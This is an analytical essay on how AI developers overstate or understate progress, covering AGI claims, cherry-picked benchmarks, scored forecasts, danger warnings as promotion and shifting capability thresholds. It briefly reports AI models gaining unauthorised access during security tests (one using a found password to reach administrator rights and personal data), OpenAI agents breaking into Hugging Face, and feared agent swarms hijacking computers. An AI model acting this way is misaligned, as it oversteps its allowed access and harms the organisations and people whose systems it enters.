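The Next Web reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and held $99 billion of shares in its customers, so it gains both when those customers buy chips and when their value rises. Nvidia had not yet booked the revenue from the 400,000 chips. Crusoe was raising about $3 billion at a valuation of nearly $30 billion, and calling its main site the birthplace of AGI strengthens its pitch to lenders.

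Huang's earlier statements are better evidence of overstatement than his motive. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant AI that could create a billion-dollar company, and declared that it was already here. In September he declared this again without mentioning that definition. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that until someone sees it happen "it's a hypothetical." By his March definition, Huang's September claim went further than his evidence. The claim is easier to support under a looser definition he gave in March 2024, software that does very well on a set of human tests.

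Brockman's claim is harder to judge. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work, and the company's own results for Astra were uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 (use of ordinary computer software) and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line). But Brockman presumably knew about the stronger internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI published on 8 September. His private evidence was probably better than what reporters could see, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said.

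Outsiders disagreed. Forrester, a technology research and advisory company, had published its own criteria for AGI in August 2025 and concluded that Astra met the first of four stages. Astra had written its own software tools during a test and learned from its mistakes within a session, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Forrester rated its ability to collaborate as thin and called Astra "barely competent" overall. Because Forrester wrote the criteria a year before it could know the result, its verdict deserves more weight than Huang's, even if few researchers would accept such a low standard.

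Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The economist Basil Halperin, of the University of Virginia, was equally sure that AGI had not arrived. He had just spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 while it moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but his experience with that model is weak evidence about Astra.

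On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which Altman reposted and called important. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. A company interested only in its valuation would be unlikely to say that weekend that its growth might have to slow, unless one thinks such warnings are themselves promotion.

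### What the share prices can show

American markets were closed on Monday for Labor Day, so Tuesday 8 September was investors' first chance to react to Huang. Roytburg reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI and other AI companies, rose 15 percent. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, rose 2 percent, and Nvidia fell 2 percent. The 15 percent figure probably describes one moment in the day. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ:CRWV) Shares Up 11.7%* (Walen, 2026) lists a previous close of $89.36, a high of $104.59, which is 17 percent higher, and a last trade at $99.83.

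If Huang hoped to raise Nvidia's share price, he failed that day, as he had in March, when it slipped 0.3 percent after his interview with Fridman. Luria thought investors were responding to the Astra model rather than to the label. In his view, the companies that depend most on OpenAI gained because Astra put OpenAI in the lead for the first time in about a year. Nvidia was already so large that traders sold its shares to buy others, such as CoreWeave's.

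But the prices can't confirm Luria's reading either, because other events could have affected them. Astra had been public since Thursday, so investors had already had Friday to trade on it. SoftBank's main listing is in Tokyo, where the market was also open on Monday. On Tuesday, Nebius (2026), a competitor of CoreWeave, announced that the software company Palantir had chosen it as its preferred supplier of computing for customers who want control of their own AI systems. Investors may have taken this as a sign of strong demand for all such suppliers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out the same day. OpenAI's own share price would matter most to Brockman, but the company is private, so it has no stock market price. Later that month, Altman said he had no timeline for a listing, according to *'We now have an AI research intern'* (Constantin, 2026).

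Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and businesses that expect rapid growth want to borrow, and both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about a point to real rates, so the growth of 10 percent or more that AI leaders sometimes talk about would bring real rates to around 10 percent. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, but he told Roytburg that they had not risen to anything like that level. Lenders as a group evidently didn't expect extremely rapid growth, despite what developers said. Lenders could be wrong. They could also accept that AGI exists but doubt that it will change the economy quickly, because rates reflect only the growth they expect.

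### Whether promotion pays

Researchers can reduce the effect of coincidental news by studying many companies that made similar announcements on different dates. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau did this in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), a study of 95 companies that adopted "dotcom" names between June 1998 and July 1999. They calculated how far each company's share price moved beyond what the wider market would explain, then aligned the results by announcement date and averaged them so that unrelated news would tend to cancel out.

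The shares gained about 74 percent on average over the ten days around the announcement. The gain didn't fade in the months that followed, and companies with little internet business gained about as much as those with a lot, so investors were paying for the name. *Managerial Actions in Response to a Market Downturn* (2005), by Cooper, Rau and three colleagues, found that companies that removed the dotcom label after the crash gained about 64 percent over the 60 days around the change.

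Many of these companies were small and thinly traded, while most of the money behind frontier developers comes from large investors who can ask to see private figures. But the label "AI" seems to have influenced professional investors too. *The State of AI* (2019), by the venture capital firm MMC Ventures, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups that others had classed as AI companies and found no evidence of significant AI in about 40 percent of them. Start-ups with the label attracted 15 to 50 percent more funding than other software companies. This premium is weaker evidence than the name changes, because real AI companies may have deserved more funding. It also concerns whether a company uses AI, which is easier for an investor to check than a frontier developer's claims about AGI.

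### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also overstate progress by publishing only its best scores. In 2025 the best-known public ranking of AI models was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests among 243 models and found that the site had let a few large developers test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, and it entered a specially tuned version of one Llama 4 model, Maverick, in the ranking.

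Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores 17 points apart. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. The site did award the score that the developer reports, but readers don't know about the other 26.

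Training on data from the site also raised scores. As the team increased the share of this data in a model's training, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with no matching gain in general knowledge. Many of the team worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competed on the same ranking, and the site's operators disputed several of the findings. New votes after a model's release would also remove some of the luck from its score. Still, nobody has offered an innocent reason for hiding the other scores that would make the published one a fair summary.

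When Astra came out, Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated," which fits the 99.9 percent that Astra scored with a special adapter but not the 62.7 percent it scored under the standard set-up.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science work, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems set by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation." The site marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5's own answers cited those papers, so the claim was clearly an overstatement. Weil might have wanted to impress people, but he could just as easily have misread what the site meant by "open."

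Anyone who decided after the embarrassment in October 2025 that talk of AI doing original mathematics was hype would have been wrong within months. In January 2026 amateur mathematicians used GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system from the start-up Harmonic to solve Erdős problem 728, for which nobody had found an earlier solution. By September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Axios reported that Astra had helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

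### How dated forecasts turned out

Most statements about AGI have no date or threshold, but company leaders have made some forecasts that outsiders can score. The table lists nine of the better-known ones. The list is skewed toward bold forecasts, because people remember them more readily than dull ones.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2024 | April 2026 | Missed |
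| Altman: AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 percent of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Missed in general, roughly met at Anthropic |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed in general, close in some teams |
| Anthropic: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
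| Altman: systems that can work out new insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Met |
| Altman: an "intern-level" AI research assistant | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own definition |
| Altman: a "legitimate AI researcher" | October 2025 | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Brockman: much better models this year | Spring 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He didn't specify whose code. He was clearly wrong about the software industry as a whole. Even Google, which had an incentive to report a high figure, put its own share at well over 30 percent in April 2025. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was now writing 90 percent of code within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Anthropic told *Fortune* in January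 2026 that its company-wide share was between 70 and 90 percent.

Amodei's prediction came roughly true at his own company, a little later than he said it would, but it was much too early for everyone else. The measure also sounds more dramatic than it is, because programmers who no longer type the code still have to specify and check it, as he acknowledged at the time. Still, the work changed in the direction he described. In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that software engineers were becoming managers of AI agents and no longer needed to know where the semicolons go.

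In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) recorded the target that week, so OpenAI had set it in advance. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

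Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. One measurement was 3.1 workdays of labour by AI agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents do bounded pieces of it. OpenAI's claim is still believable, because METR thought AI was probably behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, whose models are similar in strength to OpenAI's.

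Musk, who runs the developer xAI, told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years." Forrester notes that before Astra, the best models still scored about 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzles that people can solve. Altman's forecast about agents changing companies' output, in his essay *Reflections*, came partly true in programming, but he didn't say how large the change had to be.

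In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out novel insights. The forecast turned out to be modest, since OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes before the year was over. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told Big Technology in the spring of 2026 that the company had "line of sight" to much better models that year, and Astra arrived in September.

Of the seven forecasts that have come due or that events have already settled, three came true, one came partly true and three missed. All three misses were too early, an error that suits a company raising money. The successful forecasts were also easier to meet, because "much better" and "intern-level" are vague. But they also covered a narrower subject, namely what the speaker's own company would build within about a year, which insiders can partly see in their training runs. The misses were about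 the whole software industry or a comparison with every human being.

The timing of the forecasts is another clue to developers' motives. In late 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI could be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he was saying three to five. Altman and Amodei became more confident over the same months. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved almost none, which gave all three a technical reason to revise their views. In January OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data centre project costing more than $100 billion, which gave Altman a financial reason too. Hassabis shortened his forecast even though he had less need to impress investors, because Google could pay for its AI research out of profits.

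Critics have made bad forecasts too. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about this.

Such forecasts are therefore more than sales talk, since someone who took Amodei's prediction about code and added a year or two would have understood the future of programming better than someone who ignored it. The leaders seem to be mostly sincere optimists who also have a commercial reason to predict earlier dates. They deserve a fair amount of trust about what their own models will do in the next year, and much less about how soon the rest of the economy will change. Listeners can do little to correct a declaration like Huang's, which has no definition and no test.

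## Whether warnings of danger are a form of promotion

Frontier developers also warn that their own products could be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, whose company sells AI, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a warning is also a claim about progress, because only a very capable system could do so much damage.

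Critics give three reasons why AI developers might warn of danger even if the danger were imaginary. A dangerous product sounds powerful, which attracts money. Talk of a distant catastrophe draws regulators' attention away from the harm AI already does. And strict rules favour the companies already ahead, which can afford to comply.

### Danger as a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for critical writing that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype." He was mostly criticizing academics and journalists. A critic who warns that Facebook can control minds, for example, repeats what Facebook would like its advertisers to believe. Vice later applied the idea to AI, writing that stories of ruin are "what people tell you when they're selling something." The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry,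 wrote in 2025 that arguments about existential risk portray AI systems "as all-powerful (when in reality they're flawed)." The systems are still flawed, but they have become much more capable since then, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows.

If danger attracts money, a company should stress it most when it talks to investors, and investors should pay more after hearing about it.

Some critics thought the publicity around Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, was a case of warnings serving as promotion. Anthropic was well known in spring 2026 for this frightening model, which few people could use, while it was preparing to sell shares. It had trained a model of this class by February 2026 but at first gave it only to a few partners, to strengthen their defences, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).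 On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted confidential draft documents for a share sale. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) reports that the company released Mythos to the public eight days later, with guardrails against uses such as hacking.

The technology writer Om Malik objected in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) that a mythos is a story people receive rather than verify. He called Anthropic's manner "authority posing as confessional cosplay." City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that by September the British politician Darren Jones had written to the UN secretary-general and mentioned claims of "marketing hype" before share sales.

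The timing is weak evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares for much of the year, so almost any announcement would have looked convenient. Anthropic also lost sales by holding the model back. In October Amodei put the delay at about four months and listed it among the sacrifices his company had made for safety. He wrote this less than a week before Anthropic published its share-sale documents, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Anthropic has also admitted that it underestimated how much computing power it would need, so a wide release may have been difficult anyway. But people did not have to take the danger on trust, because the partners could check whether Mythos found flaws in their own software.

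GPT-2 is a better example for the critics. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes how OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it considered this language model too dangerous to release in full, then released it in stages over the rest of the year. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and the announcement made OpenAI much better known.

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, gives a more direct test because its main readers are investors. A company must file an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In the risk factors, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic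 or existential risks to humanity."

The introduction to Anthropic's SEC filing is about benefits. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the introduction's prediction that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and greatly increase economic growth. Anthropic also told investors that AI would change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did. The company was promoting the power of its technology, but it put the danger in the section that lists reasons not to buy its shares.

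Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot." He observes that the company mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", treats controlling its models as a mostly routine problem, and tries to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz is more worried about AI than most people, so he would find most companies' accounts too mild. But Amodei's public statements support him here. Amodei gives odds of up to one in four, while the S-1's sentence on existential risk gives no odds and doesn't identify anyone who holds the concern.

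One would expect the opposite from a company that thought danger sold shares. This is partly because a company is liable for false statements in an S-1, so its lawyers list every risk in flat language. Executives may sound different in private meetings, but the little that has leaked from those meetings is consistent with the filing. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the company's finance chief was meeting would-be investors and that the prospectus would dwell on public hostility to AI as a problem for the business.

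Anthropic's valuation is harder to interpret. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the company was worth about $965 billion when it began the paperwork to go public, and about $1 trillion as a public company in November. The industry's most alarming month of publicity ever fell between those dates. The rise of about 4 percent is far smaller than the 74 percent that companies gained in ten days by adding "dotcom" to their names. However, Anthropic's sales growth slowed over the summer, which could have hidden a boost from the publicity. The warnings evidently didn't frighten many buyers away, since the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

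### Distraction from present harms

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, that warnings about the end of humanity distract from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. AI Now similarly argues that talk of existential risk has "narrowed the scope for policy intervention" to a quarrel between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down.

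This argument depends on people having a limited amount of concern, so that hearing about extinction makes them worry less about wrongful arrests. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested that in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned people more in any case.

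Legislators have limited time, so warnings of extinction might still lead them to neglect present harms, even if the public can worry about both. California addressed both kinds of harm in the autumn of 2025. It enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and within weeks it also enacted SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to respond to users who talk about suicide. One state in one year doesn't settle the question, and California might have done more about surveillance or policing if nobody had mentioned extinction.

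The distinction between distant and present danger has also become less clear. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, change settings and open an individual's personal information. People who fear a loss of control over AI and people who want regulators to deal with actual harm could both cite that incident.

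Bender and Hanna have a stronger point about who is harmed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic tells investors at length how AI might hurt them but says little to everyone else about how it might hurt the public. But an S-1 exists to inform investors, so his complaint is mainly about the lack of a similar document for the public.

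### Rules that favour the leaders

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Rules with high fixed costs, for example, can favor large companies. Suppose a testing law costs every developer $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would pay about 0.15 percent of its annual revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $200 million would pay half of its revenue.

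If Anthropic warns of danger to win rules that would drive out start-ups, we would expect it to ask for strict rules and its weaker rivals to object. In June 2026 Amodei did call for binding regulation, modelled on how the United States certifies aircraft, and he listed state laws that the company had supported, including SB 53. But SB 53 is poorly suited to driving out start-ups, because it puts its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million.

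Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company lobbied against mandatory safety plans, an independent agency and enforcement before harm occurs. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar charge in October about a draft federal bill that he believed Anthropic was promoting. He said the bill would override tougher state laws and make it hard for the federal government to halt a dangerous system. The two sets of critics could both be right that Anthropic shapes regulation to suit itself, but they contradict each other on whether the rules it wants are too strict or too weak.

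The accusation that warnings of danger are a form of promotion reached its widest audience with the calls to slow down in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's fear that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's policy chief then asked Congress for mandatory testing, a power to block unsafe models and a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

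The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei was making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic." The chip ban would hold back Chinese competitors, but a power to block the most advanced models would first restrict companies like Anthropic.

Amodei's timing gives cynics more reason for suspicion. He published nine days after GPT-6 Astra put OpenAI in the lead, and a company that has just fallen behind gains from a general slowdown. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, adds that slower development could cut Anthropic's spending on computing and improve its accounts just before the share sale.

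This doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed. Altman wrote the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators similar access, although his company had the most to lose from a pause. Musk agreed too. Both had their own reasons. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had angered Congress, and Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Agreeing also committed the companies to little. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes clear in the S-1 that it will admit the evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does, so it can keep its current pace until then.

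If Anthropic meant its warnings to win over regulators, the effort has gone badly. In its S-1, the company warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas, but that it expected to keep speaking out.

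In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. But that dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, so it is better evidence of what happens when a developer restricts a customer than of what happens when it predicts catastrophe. The White House responded to the warnings themselves more coldly than a captured regulator would.

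### Warnings from people with little to sell

People worried about machines taking over long before anyone could profit from saying so. Alan Turing told a British audience in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Amodei recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, many of whom work at universities, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

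Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He warned more after he left, when he had no employer to promote, which is evidence that his warnings weren't only promotion. He isn't fully independent, because he was an early investor in Cohere, a smaller developer, and a scientist's reputation grows with the importance of his field. Neither interest seems enough to explain why he gave up a senior job at Google.

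The researcher Jacob Coxon is a more recent case. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, then quit the industry in September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks later. Someone trying to raise the share price would have been very unlikely to choose that message.

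Because these people share the fear, companies probably didn't invent it, but that doesn't show that any particular forecast is correct. Hinton could be right to worry about AI even if Amodei is wrong about how soon it could take over the internet.

### Sincere warnings that still pay

AI Now argues that motives hardly matter. It claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, and cites Hinton as an example. On this view, a sincere warning from a respected scientist is better advertising than an insincere one from a chief executive, because more people believe it.

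The technology writer White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who suggests that Anthropic's safety arguments work because "to Anthropic, they aren't justifications." In his view, the company really believes that it alone takes the danger seriously enough, and this belief leads it to excuse one decision after another, including decisions that make it richer.

Coxon's career shows one way a sincere warning can benefit the company that gives it. The news site The State of AI reports that he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so the company's warnings had helped it recruit a researcher from its main rival. After he left, he still described the safety work there as sincere, but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and still had it at $183 billion,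 but had removed it by the time it was worth $380 billion. This timing fits Coxon's account, though Tech Trenches concedes that it doesn't prove the money caused the change.

The critics are probably right that warnings help Anthropic with some audiences, especially recruits and customers who want a careful supplier. They have much less evidence that the warnings overstate what AI can do. A company can believe its warning, profit from it and still be correct. Amodei's prediction about the internet at least has a date, so people can judge it between March and September 2027.

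## Why developers understate progress near a threshold

A capability threshold in a law or a company's own safety policy gives a developer an incentive to be judged below it. A developer has no extra duties until it crosses the threshold, when the full set applies at once, so a small difference in what it reports can make a large difference to what it has to do.

Suppose the duties begin when AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. A company working at ten times its old speed couldn't plausibly claim a speed-up below 2, but a company close to 2 could do so by settling a few doubtful questions in its own favour. If four such choices each lower its measured speed-up by 5 percent, the result falls by about 19 percent, and any true speed-up below about 2.45 is measured as below 2. Each choice could be defensible, and the people who made them might never notice that every one lowered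 the result.

Economists have measured how firms respond to such a threshold. In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that they clustered just under 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour, so even a modest cost was enough to keep many firms below the threshold.

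Some of those firms stopped hiring at 49, but others seem to have had more employees than they reported. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier, writing in the French statistics office's journal in 2010, found a much weaker cluster in payroll records than in tax records, where firms state their own headcount.

An AI developer could likewise limit the model itself, by training it with slightly less computing power than would trigger a law, or it could describe the model as less capable than it is. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few to reveal a cluster just below a threshold, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

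### The thresholds in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly defined thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can count, rather than by the model's abilities. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American states' is ten times higher.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
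| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Since January 2026 |
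| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same computation and revenue figures | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The largest developers have little to gain from understating their progress to avoid these triggers. Their newest models have almost certainly passed both computation figures, and Anthropic earns more than $500 million in revenue every few days. The triggers probably matter more to a smaller company approaching them, which can avoid the duties by training a slightly smaller model.

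Once a developer crosses a regulatory threshold, its judgement matters again. Under the EU Act, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it, which is easier to argue about a weak model. SB 53 requires large developers to define their own capability thresholds and explain how they assess them. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that picks the lower of two reasonable estimates would probably qualify for the exemption.

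### Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for automated research that depends directly on what AI can do. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Under the version in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it decides that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

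Acceleration counts as dramatic when it meets three conditions: Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, AI's automation of research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. At twice the rate, two years of progress happen in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9 (three times the computing power and three times the efficiency), a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

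Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects by the time it meets the threshold. By then it also plans to be logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and finding holes in its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them. If Anthropic redacts a risk report covering a model past the threshold so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, it must obtain an outside review. It promises to delay development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

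Those duties are light compared with a mandatory pause, so developers gain fairly little formally by staying below the threshold. The informal benefits were probably larger in 2026, because a company that announces its AI is dramatically speeding up AI research invites attention from legislators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

Anthropic also judges its own risk assessments. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, have the final say on whether an assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only after the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so no outsider has to check a conclusion that a model hasn't crossed it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can request a review earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the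 August 2026 report.

### Changing the definition

Anthropic revised its test for dramatic acceleration twice between February and July 2026.

| In effect from | Test |
|---|---|
| 24 February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 2 April | Progress runs at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, and the trend could lead to greater acceleration |
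| 8 July | Progress must also run at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and greater acceleration must seem likely |

The February test replaced an older threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older threshold. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later it introduced a complete rewrite of the policy. The timing looks convenient, although Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much like the one the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

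The threshold in the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was ambiguous. Readers pointed out that it could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress, and described the change as a clarification. How close Anthropic was to the threshold depended heavily on which reading applied. In a March poll of 130 research staff, cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI. If the threshold had concerned productivity, and the staff were right, Anthropic would already have been well past it.

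The July revision could only make the threshold harder to meet, since it added one condition and strengthened another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's models gain 20 points a year on some index. Without AI's help they would gain only 9, because good ideas are getting harder to find, and in their best earlier period they gained 12 a year. Under the April test the ratio is 20 ÷ 9, or 2.2, so Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Under the July test the ratio 20 ÷ 12 must also be high enough, and at 1.7 it isn't.

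Anthropic had a good reason for the change. The threshold is meant to catch the point at which AI starts to improve AI faster and faster. If AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady. Anthropic conceded in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it listed the updated threshold among the policy changes at the front of its *Risk Report* (2026). But the new test took effect only a week before 15 July, the date of the report's assessment of the company's models. A company that changes a test just before applying it to its own models can't expect outsiders to assume it had good reasons, even when the new test is better.

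Mowshowitz expects this to happen again. He predicts that if a frontier developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with a model that is obviously dangerous but below the threshold. Both responses may be sensible at the time, but they defeat the purpose of committing in advance.

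### Choosing a measure and testing hard enough

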